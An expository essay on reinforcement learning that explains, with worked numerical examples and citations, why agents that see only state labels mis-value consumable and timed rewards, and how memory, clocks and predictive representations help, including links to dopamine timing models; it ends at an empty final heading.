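# Why reinforcement-learning agents that see only a state label fail on consumable and timed rewards, and what predictive representations add

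## States, labels and values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward over time as large as possible. In most of the theory, it bases each choice on a state. The simplest kind of state is a label, such as the number of the square the agent occupies on a grid, and for many textbook problems a label is enough. It is not enough when a reward can run out or is available only at a certain moment, because the value of the same square, and perhaps the best action there, then depends on what happened earlier. To solve this, researchers have tried either adding some record of the past to the state or building the state from predictions about the future.

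### How an agent values a state

Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ; the environment responds with a reward rₜ and a new observation oₜ₊₁, and the cycle starts again. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy, π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. What the agent tries to make large is the discounted return,

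Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it makes the agent prefer the shorter way to a reward. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that everything stops at the next step. A reward of 1 at every step for ever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

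The value function turns the return into a property of states:

V(s) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ r(sₜ₊ₖ) ], with sₜ = s and k = 0, 1, 2, …

The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. The present state's reward counts in full, and the next is multiplied by γ. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* numbers the rewards one step later, which changes only the subscripts. Where the reward also depends on the action, r(s) is its average under the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward when the first action is also fixed, and an agent that acts on its values takes the action with the highest Q in the current state. V has one value for each state, and Q has one for each state and action, so neither can differ between two visits to the same state with the same action.

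Because the return satisfies Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, the values of neighbouring states constrain one another. The Bellman equation expresses the constraint:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′

The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the states that can follow it. Sutton and Barto work this out for a five-by-five grid on which the agent moves north, south, east or west with equal probability and γ is 0.9. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Cell A gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a cell near the bottom edge, while cell B gives 5 and moves it to a safer place. The centre cell gives no reward, and its neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, so its value is 0.9 × (2.3 + 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.7)/4, or about 0.7. A has a value of 8.8, less than its reward of 10, because the agent tends to bump into the edge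 afterwards. B has a value of 5.3. A gives its reward on every visit, however often the agent has already been there, so the name of the cell can serve as the state in this example.

With finitely many states, there is one such equation per state. Together they form the linear system v = r + γTv, where v and r are the vectors of values and rewards and T is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. For γ below 1, the only solution is v = (I − γT)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix, so an agent that knows T and r can compute its values directly.

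Usually it knows neither, and has to estimate V from experience. It could wait until an episode ends and average the returns that followed each state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does the job step by step instead:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + η (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))

After each step, the agent moves its old estimate for the state it left a fraction η of the way towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it reached. The TD error is the target minus the old estimate. Sutton (1988) traces the idea to Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which used the difference between its evaluations of two successive positions to correct the earlier one.

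Q-learning is closely related to this rule and applies the same kind of correction to action values. Murphy illustrates it with a column of three cells that has an exit at each end. Leaving by the lower exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate η is 1, and all estimates start at zero. After the first episode, only the step out of the lowest cell has a nonzero value, which is 1. In the second episode, moving down from the middle cell gains a value of 0.9, and in the third, moving down from the top cell gains a value of 0.81. All three values are correct, and the reward's effect has spread back one cell per episode. It can spread this way because the agent treats every arrival in a cell as the same situation, and whether that is justified depends on what the agent's state contains.

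### Environment state, observation, history and agent state

The word "state" is used for several things. The environment state is everything about the world that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent sees it. The observation is the part that reaches the agent at one step. The history hₜ is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards so far. The agent state is what the agent has computed from the history and uses to predict and act. In *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it is a function of the history, f(hₜ).

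The agent's state and the environment's state can differ greatly. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) gives the example of an agent at a computer terminal connected to the World Wide Web. Its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements and its observations are the pixels on the screen, while the environment state would have to include whatever the connected machines are doing. No agent state could hold all that. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the agent infers its state from its interaction with the environment, and that this state need not match the complete environment state.

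In practice, an agent usually keeps a running summary zₜ of its history and updates it at each step from the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), which concerns problems where observations only partly reveal the environment state, points out that researchers usually assume the observation includes the reward. If it does not, the reward has to be a separate input to the update. This matters for a reward that runs out, because having just received it may be the agent's only sign that it is gone.

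Textbooks often assume that the observation completely reveals the environment state, and then use one letter, s, for all of these except the history. This shorthand is harmless as long as the assumption holds.

A state label is the name of the current state, such as "cell 7", with no record of earlier states or events. It is the simplest agent state in common use. Programs usually encode it as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per state, in which the current state's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. This avoids a problem with using the plain number 7, which would make cell 7 look nearly the same as cell 8 and larger than cell 3.

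It avoids it by making all states equally unlike one another. Suppose that the agent computes values as a weighted sum of its inputs, V(s) = w·x(s). With a one-hot x(s) the sum picks out a single weight, so V(s) is just the weight that belongs to s. The TD update for such a sum changes the weights in proportion to x(s), which means that it changes that one weight and leaves the rest alone. Whatever the agent learns in cell 7 therefore has no direct effect on its estimate for cell 8. The inner product of any two different one-hot vectors is 0, whether the cells are neighbours or lie at opposite corners of the grid. The scheme amounts to a lookup table, and Murphy points out the price: since a table does not generalise from one entry to another, the agent must gather data for every combination of state and action. (A neural network with several layers can spread a change from one label to others,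 but the labels themselves give it no hint as to which states are alike.)

Giving a richer state its own label does not help an agent reuse what it has learned in other states. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) describes states as pairs (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the agent's progress in its task. The agent cannot use what it learns about an action in (s, q) when it is in (s, q′), even though the action has the same effect on the environment in both.

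### The Markov property

Everything in the theory above leans on one condition. A state has the Markov property if, given the current state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward:

P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, earlier history), for every possible earlier history

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states that have the Markov property, a set of actions, the transition probabilities, the rewards and usually a discount factor.

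Sutton and Barto call the Markov property "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". This seems more useful than the way people often speak, as if some environments were Markovian and others were not. If remembering something from five steps ago improves a prediction, the state was missing that information. A McGill University lecture, *Markov Decision Processes*, counts anything the agent should have remembered, such as earlier image frames or earlier words, as part of the state. One can always satisfy the condition by enlarging the state, if necessary until it contains the entire past.

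An agent that uses its full history as its state is in a new state at every step, so it never reuses the values it stores in a table. The McGill lecture represents all possible interactions as an infinite tree and assumes that its paths fall into a finite number of clusters, so that similar situations recur and experience with one path applies to others. A good state merges as many histories as possible without aliasing, which means merging histories that require different predictions or actions.

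The Bellman equation relies on the Markov condition when it replaces Gₜ₊₁ with V(s′). This step replaces the expected return given everything that led to s′ with the expected return given s′ alone, and the two are equal only if the route to s′ makes no difference to what comes after. If the route does make a difference, the equations can still have a solution, but the value for s′ need not be the expected return after any particular route. When the condition holds, the best policy that looks only at the current state is as good as the best policy that looks at complete histories. For cases in between, the lecture advises treating the state as an approximation to a Markov state and expecting better results the closer it comes.

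### What belongs in the state: a grid game

Poole and Mackworth have used one small game to teach this since the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*. The agent moves about a grid of 25 squares. At most one prize is on the board at a time, always in a corner. Landing on it gives the agent a reward of 10 and makes the prize disappear. While there is no prize, one may appear in any corner at any step. Monsters can appear on certain marked squares. If one appears on the agent's square, it damages the agent, and the agent loses 10 if it was already damaged. Visiting a repair station undoes the damage.

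The square alone is not a Markov state here. A corner gives a reward of 10 if the prize is there and nothing if the agent has just taken it. A damaged agent loses 10 when it meets a monster, while an intact one loses nothing right away, so an encounter long past changes the effect of the next one. The state must therefore also include the position of the prize (four corners, or none) and whether the agent is damaged, which makes 25 × 5 × 2 = 250 states, ten for each square.

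The state does not include the monsters, although they considerably affect the agent's reward. *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, in the 2023 edition's version, explains that a monster's appearance at one moment carries no information about the future. A marked square's expected reward already accounts for the danger of standing there, and having seen a monster there does not change the odds of one appearing later. If monsters lingered for a few steps, the state would have to include them.

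Poole and Mackworth's agent observes the prize and the damage only through a state label, which is one of 250. The labels satisfy the Markov property, but they don't show that 125 of them have damage in common. The agent therefore has to learn separately for each square that damage is bad and that the repair station removes it. State labels can omit a distinction that matters or hide a similarity that would have helped the agent learn, and adding labels to fix the first problem makes the second worse.

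### Rewards that a label cannot predict

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, or at most on the latest transition. Murphy thinks this assumption is too narrow in general, and gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that is told to shear a sheep for wool. A single snapshot of the game may not show whether the agent has done it, and one reward model built for such tasks uses a run of recent frames.

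A non-Markovian reward depends on the history, not only on the current state label and action. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, the reward function takes a sequence of states instead of a single state, and the transitions are unchanged. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets the next observation depend on the whole history. The first, narrower version is the one that matters for rewards on a grid. The label of the agent's cell still predicts the next cell as well as ever, but it does not reliably predict the reward. An agent that tested its labels only by how well they predict its own movements would therefore miss the problem.

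Four kinds of reward break the Markov property for a label in this way. An agent receives a consumable reward only on its first visit to a state. The prize in the grid game is consumable until a new one appears. A diminishing reward is multiplied by a factor λ between 0 and 1 after each visit, so a state with an initial reward of 10 and λ = 0.5 gives 10, then 5, then 2.5. Setting λ to 0 gives the consumable reward, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary, inexhaustible one. To predict the next reward, the agent needs to know the number of earlier visits, which the state label doesn't include.

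A timed reward is available only at a certain time, or a certain interval after some event. For example, a cell might give a reward only at step 20, or only three steps after the agent presses a lever elsewhere. An agent that sees only the cell's label has no information about time, so it cannot tell whether it has arrived early or on time.

An order-dependent reward requires events to happen in a particular sequence. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses a mining task in which the agent must find equipment, then platinum or gold, and then go to the marketplace to collect the reward. An agent that arrives without completing the earlier steps gets nothing, even though the marketplace has the same label either way.

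## Why a consumable reward defeats a state label

The consumable reward is the easiest of these four kinds to work through in full. Three cells, L, C and R, lie in a row. The agent starts in C and can go left to L or right to R. From either end, its only move is back to C. Each end holds one berry worth 1. The agent eats the berry when it first arrives, and the berry does not grow back. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent sees only the label of its cell, so L looks the same with or without its berry.

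The agent has a choice only in C. If it bases that choice on the label alone, its policy is a single number, the probability p of going left.

### Two berries and three policies

When p = 1, the policy is "always left". The agent reaches L at step 1 and eats the berry, which is worth 0.9 as seen from the start. It returns to C at step 2 and to L at step 3, but the berry is gone, so it keeps moving between C and L without further reward. The value of "always left" is therefore 0.9, and "always right" has the same value.

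An agent that remembers eating the left berry goes right on its second trip. It eats at steps 1 and 3, which gives 0.9 + 0.9³ = 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629. No policy can beat this, because there are only two berries and the agent is at an end only on odd-numbered steps.

It is easy to overlook a third policy, which is to toss a fair coin on every visit to C. The first trip always finds a berry. Let W be the value of being in C with one berry left. Half the time the next trip finds that berry, and otherwise the agent is back in C two steps later with the same berry still to find:

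W = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.81 × W, so W = 0.45/0.595 ≈ 0.756

The coin-flip policy is then worth 0.9 + 0.81W = 0.9/0.595 ≈ 1.513.

No fixed value of p gives a higher total than p = ½. The left berry contributes 0.9p/(0.19 + 0.81p) to the value, and the right berry contributes the same expression with 1 − p in place of p. Each contribution grows more slowly as its probability rises, so moving p away from ½ lowers one contribution by more than it raises the other. The total falls to 1.456 at p = 0.7 and 1.213 at p = 0.9.

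| Policy in C | What it needs | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | the label | 0.900 |
| Fair coin | the label | 1.513 |
| Go to the end not yet visited | a memory of the first trip | 1.629 |

Every finite MDP has a best policy that is deterministic. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows that this guarantee fails when one label covers several situations, and that the best random policy can then beat the best deterministic one by any margin. Flipping a coin is a poor substitute for memory, but it stops the agent from returning to the same empty cell forever. A policy of going left on the first trip and right on the second would earn the full 1.629. Singh and colleagues point out that such a policy requires a memory of elapsed time, so it is not a policy on labels alone.

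Flipping a coin works well partly because there are only two places to look. Suppose ten cells surround C, each with a berry. An agent that remembers where it has been earns 4.161, one that picks a cell at random each time earns 3.321, and one that always visits the same cell earns 0.9. The random agent needs about 29 trips on average to find all ten berries.

### One value for several situations

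Now suppose that the agent treats the berry as a permanent property of the label, so that L gives 1 on every visit. For "always left", the Bellman equation gives V(C) = 0.9V(L) and V(L) = 1 + 0.9V(C), and therefore

V(C) = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.737

This is more than five times the true value of 0.9, because the calculation counts the same berry at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The calculation also gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. If both berries were permanent, every trip would earn 1, so "always left", the coin flip and the policy with memory would all be worth 4.737.

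The value of a state depends on which berries are left, so no single number per label is right. Under the coin-flip policy, C is worth 1.513 with two berries left, 0.756 with one and 0 with none. The value of arriving in L is 1.681 if both berries are there, 1 if only the left one is, 0.681 if only the right one is, and 0 if both are gone. A table indexed by label has one entry for all three situations in C and one for all four in L, so it must predict some of these values wrongly, and a better estimate of the reward would not fix this.

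Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues (2023) proved in *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards* that one cannot write a Bellman equation for diminishing rewards using only the values and the immediate reward. The result covers the berry, where λ = 0, so no such equation can account for the berry running out while storing only one value per label.

The three cells show why. Let V(s) be the value of starting in s with both berries uneaten. Under "always left", V(C) is 0.9 and V(L) is 1. Under "always right", V(C) is again 0.9, but V(L) is 1.81, because an agent that starts in L eats the left berry at once and the right berry two steps later. Under both policies the reward in L is 1, the next cell is C, and the value of C is 0.9. An equation that uses only these numbers must give the same V(L) for both policies, so it is wrong for at least one of them. It would need to know which berry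 the 0.9 refers to. (The first-occupancy and λ representations get round the problem by keeping a separate prediction for each cell.)

### What TD learning records

An agent that learns from experience would soon find that L often gives no reward. Suppose that it always goes left, that each episode ends after its m-th visit to L, and that the berry is back when the next episode begins. The average reward in L is then 1/m. With ten visits per episode it is 0.1, which is wrong for every visit, since the first gives 1 and the other nine give 0. The average also depends on the agent's behavior. If the agent went to L only once per episode, the average would be 1, even though the cell and the berry are the same.

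Temporal-difference learning builds its values on this average. If the learning rate shrinks gradually, the estimates settle where the upward and downward corrections cancel:

V(C) = 0.9V(L)

V(L) = 1/m + 0.9 × (m − 1)/m × V(C)

The factor (m − 1)/m appears because the agent goes back to C after every visit to L except the last. Solving the two equations gives V(C) = 0.9/(0.19m + 0.81).

| Visits to L per episode | Average reward in L | TD value of C | Average true value of C |
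|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.511 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.332 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.009 |

With ten visits, the true value of C is 0.9 at the start of the episode and 0 on the nine later visits. TD learning gives C a value of 0.332, which matches neither true value nor their average. The error comes from the update target for L, which adds 0.9 × 0.332, or about 0.299, for future reward from C even when the agent has just eaten the berry and no reward remains. The stored value of C mixes its values before and after the berry is eaten, and the update cannot separate them.

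Singh and colleagues proved that, for any process that keeps returning to all its states, TD learning on labels converges to the solution of a set of averaged Bellman equations, in which each hidden situation is weighted by how often the agent is in it. In general, this solution differs from the average of the true values. They illustrate this with an example of Sutton's in which two labels lead, without reward, to the same third label. A reward of 2 reliably follows a step later if the agent came from the first label, but not if it came from the second. One-step TD learning gives the first two labels the same value because it estimates both from the value of the third.

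In tasks that end, the agent can avoid this error by averaging complete returns. For C with ten visits, this gives 0.09, which is the correct average but not the value of C on any single visit.

The TD errors never shrink to zero. Once the values have settled in the ten-visit case, the first visit to L produces a TD error of about +0.930, the next eight produce −0.070 each, and the last produces −0.369. These errors cancel over the episode. The only upward correction comes when the agent has just eaten the berry, so the update raises the estimate for L when L has just become worthless.

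### Failing to predict and failing to act

The state label also causes a control failure. When the agent returns to C after eating the left berry, it should go right. But its policy depends only on the label, which is the same as at the start, so it must go left with the same probability as before. Even the correct value of every situation would not help, because the agent could not tell which situation it was in.

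Q-learning runs into both problems. Suppose the agent explores by tossing a coin in C, then stops learning and takes the action with the higher value. The two ends are alike, so the action values for left and right are equal, and the agent's choice depends only on how it breaks ties. It earns 0.9 if it takes the first action on its list and 1.513 if it chooses at random.

An agent can fail to predict its future reward and still act optimally. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives a two-state example in which the only reward comes on the first arrival in state s₁. From s₀, action a leads there with probability 0.1 and action b with probability 0.5. If the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, s₀ is worth 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818, before the reward and nothing afterwards, so a single value for s₀ cannot be right in both cases. Taking b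 in s₀ is still the best policy, because the agent's actions make no difference once it has had the reward. In the berry example, control fails too because there is a second berry to fetch.

An agent that sees only a label can also predict value perfectly and still earn less than it could. In an example from Singh and colleagues, situations x and y share one label. In x, action A gives a reward and leads to y, while B gives an equal penalty and leaves the agent in x. In y, B gives the reward and leads to x, while A gives the penalty and leaves the agent in y. Let the reward be 1, the penalty −1 and γ 0.9. An agent that could tell x from y would earn 1 at every step, for a value of 10. One that always takes the same action earns at best 1 and then −1 at every later step, for a value of −8. One that chooses by coin flip earns 0 on average in both situations, so the label's single value of 0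 is exactly right for x and y, but it is 10 less than the agent could earn by telling them apart.

Singh and colleagues use this example to argue that performance need not decline gradually as labels become less adequate. Merging just two situations can reduce performance by any amount, since the reward and penalty can be arbitrarily large. In the berry example, the coin flip loses only 0.116 compared with full memory, and this loss disappears as γ approaches 1. The size of the loss therefore depends on the task and can't be inferred from how much information is missing.

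Another response is to avoid states that give inconsistent rewards. McCallum describes Whitehead's Lion algorithm, which sets the value of any such state so low that the agent never returns to it. This makes sense if the agent has another way to reach its goal. In the berry example, the agent would end up with nothing to eat, because L and R are the inconsistent states and also the only places with food.

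### Non-Markovian reward decision processes

The formal name for the berry problem is a non-Markovian reward decision process, or NMRDP, which Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, define as an MDP whose reward depends on the history. For the berries, with each history written as the cells visited so far,

R(C, L) = 1, R(C, L, C, L) = 0 and R(C, L, C, R) = 1

The first two sequences end in the same cell but have different rewards, so no function of the label could produce both. Bacchus and colleagues consider this situation common. They argue that it is usually not hard to describe a robot so that its actions have Markovian effects, but that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time. Their example is a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with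 Non-Markovian Rewards*, add the condition that the robot has not yet served the coffee, which makes each request consumable, like a berry.

There are infinitely many possible histories, so nobody can list a reward for each one. Bacchus and colleagues instead attach rewards to formulas in a logic that can refer to the past. Let G stand for "the agent is in L". If the reward is attached to G alone, the agent receives it on every visit, as if the berry were permanent. To reward only the first visit, the formula has to be "G holds now and has never held before". In the three-cell example, leaving out "and has never held before" raises the value of "always left" from 0.9 to 4.737.

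A policy for an NMRDP maps histories to actions, which makes the problem hard. After ten trips from C, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories of left and right, and the standard methods based on the Bellman equation do not apply to them directly. But only four cases matter for the berries: both remain, only the left one remains, only the right one remains, or neither remains. Bacchus and colleagues' algorithm uses the formulas to work out which facts about the past matter and adds them to the state, producing an ordinary MDP.

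*Neural Reward Machines* (2024) calls regular reinforcement-learning algorithms "not applicable" to such problems. That seems a little too strong. TD learning still runs on the berries example and settles on definite values, but they are the wrong values for the problem the agent faces.

### Who supplies the better state

The fault here lies in how the state was specified, not in reinforcement learning. As with the prize in the grid game, a state that recorded which berries remained would make the reward Markovian, and the best deterministic policy would then earn 1.629. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (Powell, 2020) defines a state as the information necessary and sufficient to compute the rewards, the constraints and the next state. By this definition, "all properly modeled problems are Markovian", and the labels L, C and R are not a proper state.

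However, Powell also claims that all models of real applications are possibly non-Markovian, and attributes the apparent contradiction to a difference in perspective. In the berry example, whoever put the berries there knows what the state should contain, but the agent has only a sequence of labels and rewards, and must work out from these that there is something to remember. The objection therefore leaves open who is to supply the better state.

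Sometimes the designer can add the missing information by hand. Two yes-or-no entries would be enough for the berries. But this can be laborious even with full knowledge of the task. Bacchus and colleagues built their algorithm because people find it difficult to "hand craft" a suitable state, and Sutton and Barto describe the choice of representation as "more art than science". Thiébaux and colleagues add that many solution methods become less effective as the number of states grows. If any cell might hold something edible, the state needs a separate entry for each cell. Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani (2021), in *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of cells. A five-by-five grid would have 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, combinations of visited and unvisited cells for each position of the agent.

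In other cases no designer knows in advance what the agent will need to remember. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) argues that most tasks in practice have history-dependent rewards. Nobody has counted, but many everyday jobs do consist of steps that earn a reward only once. Researchers are still working on agents that start without the right state. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) studies decision processes in which a hidden state determines what the agent is likely to observe next. The agent sees only the history, which fully determines that hidden state.

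The missing information can be hard to find because an inadequate label can make a predictable reward look random. Suppose a slot machine replaces the berry in L and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 on each visit, and each visit to L ends the episode with probability 0.1. The average reward in L is still 0.1, as it was for the berry with ten visits per episode, and the value of C is 0.332. This value is correct for the slot machine, and remembering past visits would not improve it. TD learning on the berry arrives at this same value. To tell the two worlds apart, the agent has to compare rewards within an episode, because the slot machine sometimes gives a reward twice and the berry never does. A table with one entry per label does not record whether a reward was repeated within an episode.

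## Rewards that depend on timing

An agent that collects berries has to remember which ones it has eaten. When a reward depends on timing, the agent has to know how long ago something happened, even if nothing it sees has changed since then.

In one example, a trial begins with a tone. For the next three steps, the agent sees only a blank screen, and on each step it can wait or press a button. Pressing on the third step gives a reward of 1. Pressing earlier, or not pressing at all, ends the trial with no reward.

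### One label for three steps

All three steps have the label "blank", so a policy that depends only on the label is again a single number, the probability p of pressing. The agent succeeds if it waits twice and then presses, which has probability (1 − p)²p. The best choice, p = 1/3, succeeds in 4/27 of trials, or 14.8%. On average, the agent presses too early in 15 of 27 trials and never presses in 8.

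Randomising worked much better with the berries, where a coin flip earned about 93% as much as an agent with memory could. Here its success rate also falls as the delay grows. If the reward is due on the n-th step, the best p is 1/n, which succeeds 3.9% of the time for ten steps and 0.4% for a hundred. A deterministic policy on the label earns nothing, because it either presses on the first step or never presses.

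A counter solves the problem. The agent sets it to 1 on the first blank step, adds 1 on each later step and presses when it reaches 3. The agent then succeeds in every trial. For a delay of ten steps, it only has to count to ten.

Q-learning on the label does worse than the best random policy. If the agent explores by pressing with probability 1/3, and γ is 1, then in 27 trials it sees the first blank 27 times, the second 18 times and the third 12 times. So 12/57 of its presses come on the third step, and the learned value of pressing is 0.211. Waiting gives no reward and leads to another blank in 45 cases out of 57, so its value is 45/57 × 0.211, or 0.166. An agent acting on these values presses at once in every trial and never earns anything. Changing the amount of exploration would not help, because waiting only leads back to the same label or to the end of the trial, so its value can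 never exceed that of pressing.

Langdon, Song and Niv, in *Uncovering the ‘state’*, point out that a delay between a cue and its outcome makes a task partially observable unless the agent can see a clock. What the agent has to remember depends on the task, though. In one example, the agent earns a reward by pressing a lever after a green light, or by not pressing it after a red light. The lever appears after a variable delay. The agent has to remember the colour of the light, but the length of the delay doesn't matter.

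### Time limits

Programmers often train agents in episodes of fixed length, resetting the environment after, say, 1,000 steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that this can cause the same kind of aliasing. A state is worth less near the end of an episode than at the start, because the agent has little time left to earn rewards, but its label is the same.

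The smallest example has one state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each episode lasts ten steps. If the task really ends after ten steps, the state is worth 6.51 at the first step and 1 at the last. If the limit applies only during training, the state is worth 10 throughout. A TD learner with no clock that treats the time limit as a real ending gets neither result. Nine visits out of ten lead back to the same state, so its estimate settles at 5.26, the solution of V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9V.

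| How the agent handles the limit | Value with 10 steps left | With 5 left | With 1 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is real and the agent sees the remaining time | 6.51 | 4.10 | 1.00 |
| The limit is only for training and the agent looks past it | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| The agent has no clock and treats the limit as an ending | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The clockless agent's 5.26 is wrong under either reading of the time limit, so Pardo and colleagues recommend a remedy for each. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. Elapsed time, which the agent can count itself, is enough when the limit never varies. If the limit exists only for training, the agent should bootstrap through the cutoff, keeping r + γV(s′) as its TD target at the last step instead of using r alone. It should drop γV(s′) only at a real ending, such as a robot falling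 over.

The choice depends on what the agent is supposed to achieve. In the paper's "Last Moment" problem, the agent can stay in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1, but it cannot leave B and receives −1 at every later step. In an episode of ten steps without discounting, jumping at the first step gives a total of −8 and jumping at the last gives 1. An agent without a clock does best to stay in A and earn nothing, while one that sees the remaining time can wait nine steps and then jump. Bootstrapping through the deadline would be a mistake because the deadline is central to this task.

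A deadline can also change how much risk is worth taking. In another of their problems, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars has to reach an exit. Staying in the queue advances the car one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking advances it with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. When the car is one slot from the exit, the best action depends on the time left. With one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, staying in the queue first and overtaking only if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, whereas overtaking straight away succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

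Even when the best policy needs no clock, an agent may fail to learn it without one. Pardo and colleagues built a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put is free, and episodes last three steps from a random starting cell. The best plan is to go to a goal if one is within reach and otherwise to stay put, and a table with one action per cell could store it. But Q-learning without a clock gives a cell next to the larger goal a value of 49, and this value spreads to cells further away. By their formula, a cell four moves from that goal gets a value of about 12, although an agent starting there could not reach the goal in time. The agent learns to set off for the nearest goal even when it is out of reach, which is wrong both for three-step episodes and for a task with no time limit. An agent that also sees the remaining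 time learns the best plan for three steps. One that bootstraps from the last state when the time limit ends an episode learns to go for the goal worth 50 from anywhere, which is right if the limit is only for training.

The two remedies also produced different behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward. With the remaining time as an input, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline, which gains distance but would end in a fall if the simulation continued. With bootstrapping, a robot trained only on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps. Many agents manage without either remedy. Pardo and colleagues suggest that the limit may be so long that the agent rarely meets it, the discount factor may make the distant end unimportant, or something the agent can observe, such as the distance covered, may reveal the time.

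### Time in models of animal learning

Conditioning experiments involve the same blank delay. In a typical experiment, an animal learns that a tone predicts a drop of juice a few seconds later. Researchers often model this with TD learning because the activity of some dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain is much like the TD error. These neurons fire more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one fails to arrive. To predict when the juice will arrive, the model needs some representation of the time since the tone.

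The *complete serial compound* has one input for each time step after the cue. Each input is 1 on its own step and 0 on all the others (Gershman, Moustafa and Ludvig, 2014, *Time representation in reinforcement learning models of the basal ganglia*). For the button example, the inputs on the three steps would be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). This is a one-hot label for the counter, so it solves the task, but what the agent learns about one step does not carry over to the next.

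The main criticism of the model is that it assumes a perfect clock. If the juice comes early, the input for the usual time still predicts juice, so the model produces a large negative error then. Gershman and colleagues report that Hollerman and Schultz found little change in dopamine activity at that moment. When the juice does not come at all, dopamine activity dips less, and for longer, than the model predicts.

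Another criticism has weakened. One-step TD learning passes value back one step per trial, so the dopamine burst should move gradually from the reward to the cue. *Timing and expectation of reward* (2014) states that experiments do not show this shift. It also notes that the model can avoid the prediction by using very long eligibility traces, fading records of recent inputs that let one error correct many earlier steps. However, *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) reports that small signals do move backwards in some tasks.

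Ludvig, Sutton and Kehoe proposed *microstimuli* in 2008 as a less exact clock. In the version that Gershman and colleagues describe, the cue leaves a trace y, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.985 at each step. Each of D inputs responds most strongly around a particular height of the trace. Apart from a constant factor, input d is

xₜ(d) = yₜ exp(−(yₜ − d/D)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how wide a range of heights the input responds to. Because the trace falls more and more slowly, later inputs stay active for longer. The trace takes about 8 steps to fall from 0.9 to 0.8, but about 46 to fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The inputs overlap, so learning about one moment also affects its neighbours, and the model's sense of time becomes less precise as the delay grows.

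Some direct evidence supports this kind of code. Adler and colleagues recorded from a monkey's putamen, a region deep in the brain, and found groups of neurons whose activity peaked at different times after a cue. The later peaks were broader. The microstimulus model also predicts larger TD errors for rewards after longer delays, because its estimate of when they will arrive is less precise. Gershman and colleagues cite Fiorillo and colleagues, who found that the dopamine response to a reward grew as the delay increased from 1 to 16 seconds. But Langdon and colleagues describe Fiorillo's evidence as showing only a weak dependence on delay, so it is less decisive than it may seem.

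The main weakness of microstimuli is that the modeller determines how the model's timing becomes less precise by choosing the number of inputs, their width and their rate of decay. The inputs also overlap, so those centred on the time of the reward are still active just afterwards, and the model keeps predicting a reward that has already arrived. It then has to learn negative weights for the reward's own microstimuli to cancel this prediction. *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* (2017) notes that TD learning was developed primarily as a model of learning, without the explicit aim of explaining timing.

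### Networks that learn a time code

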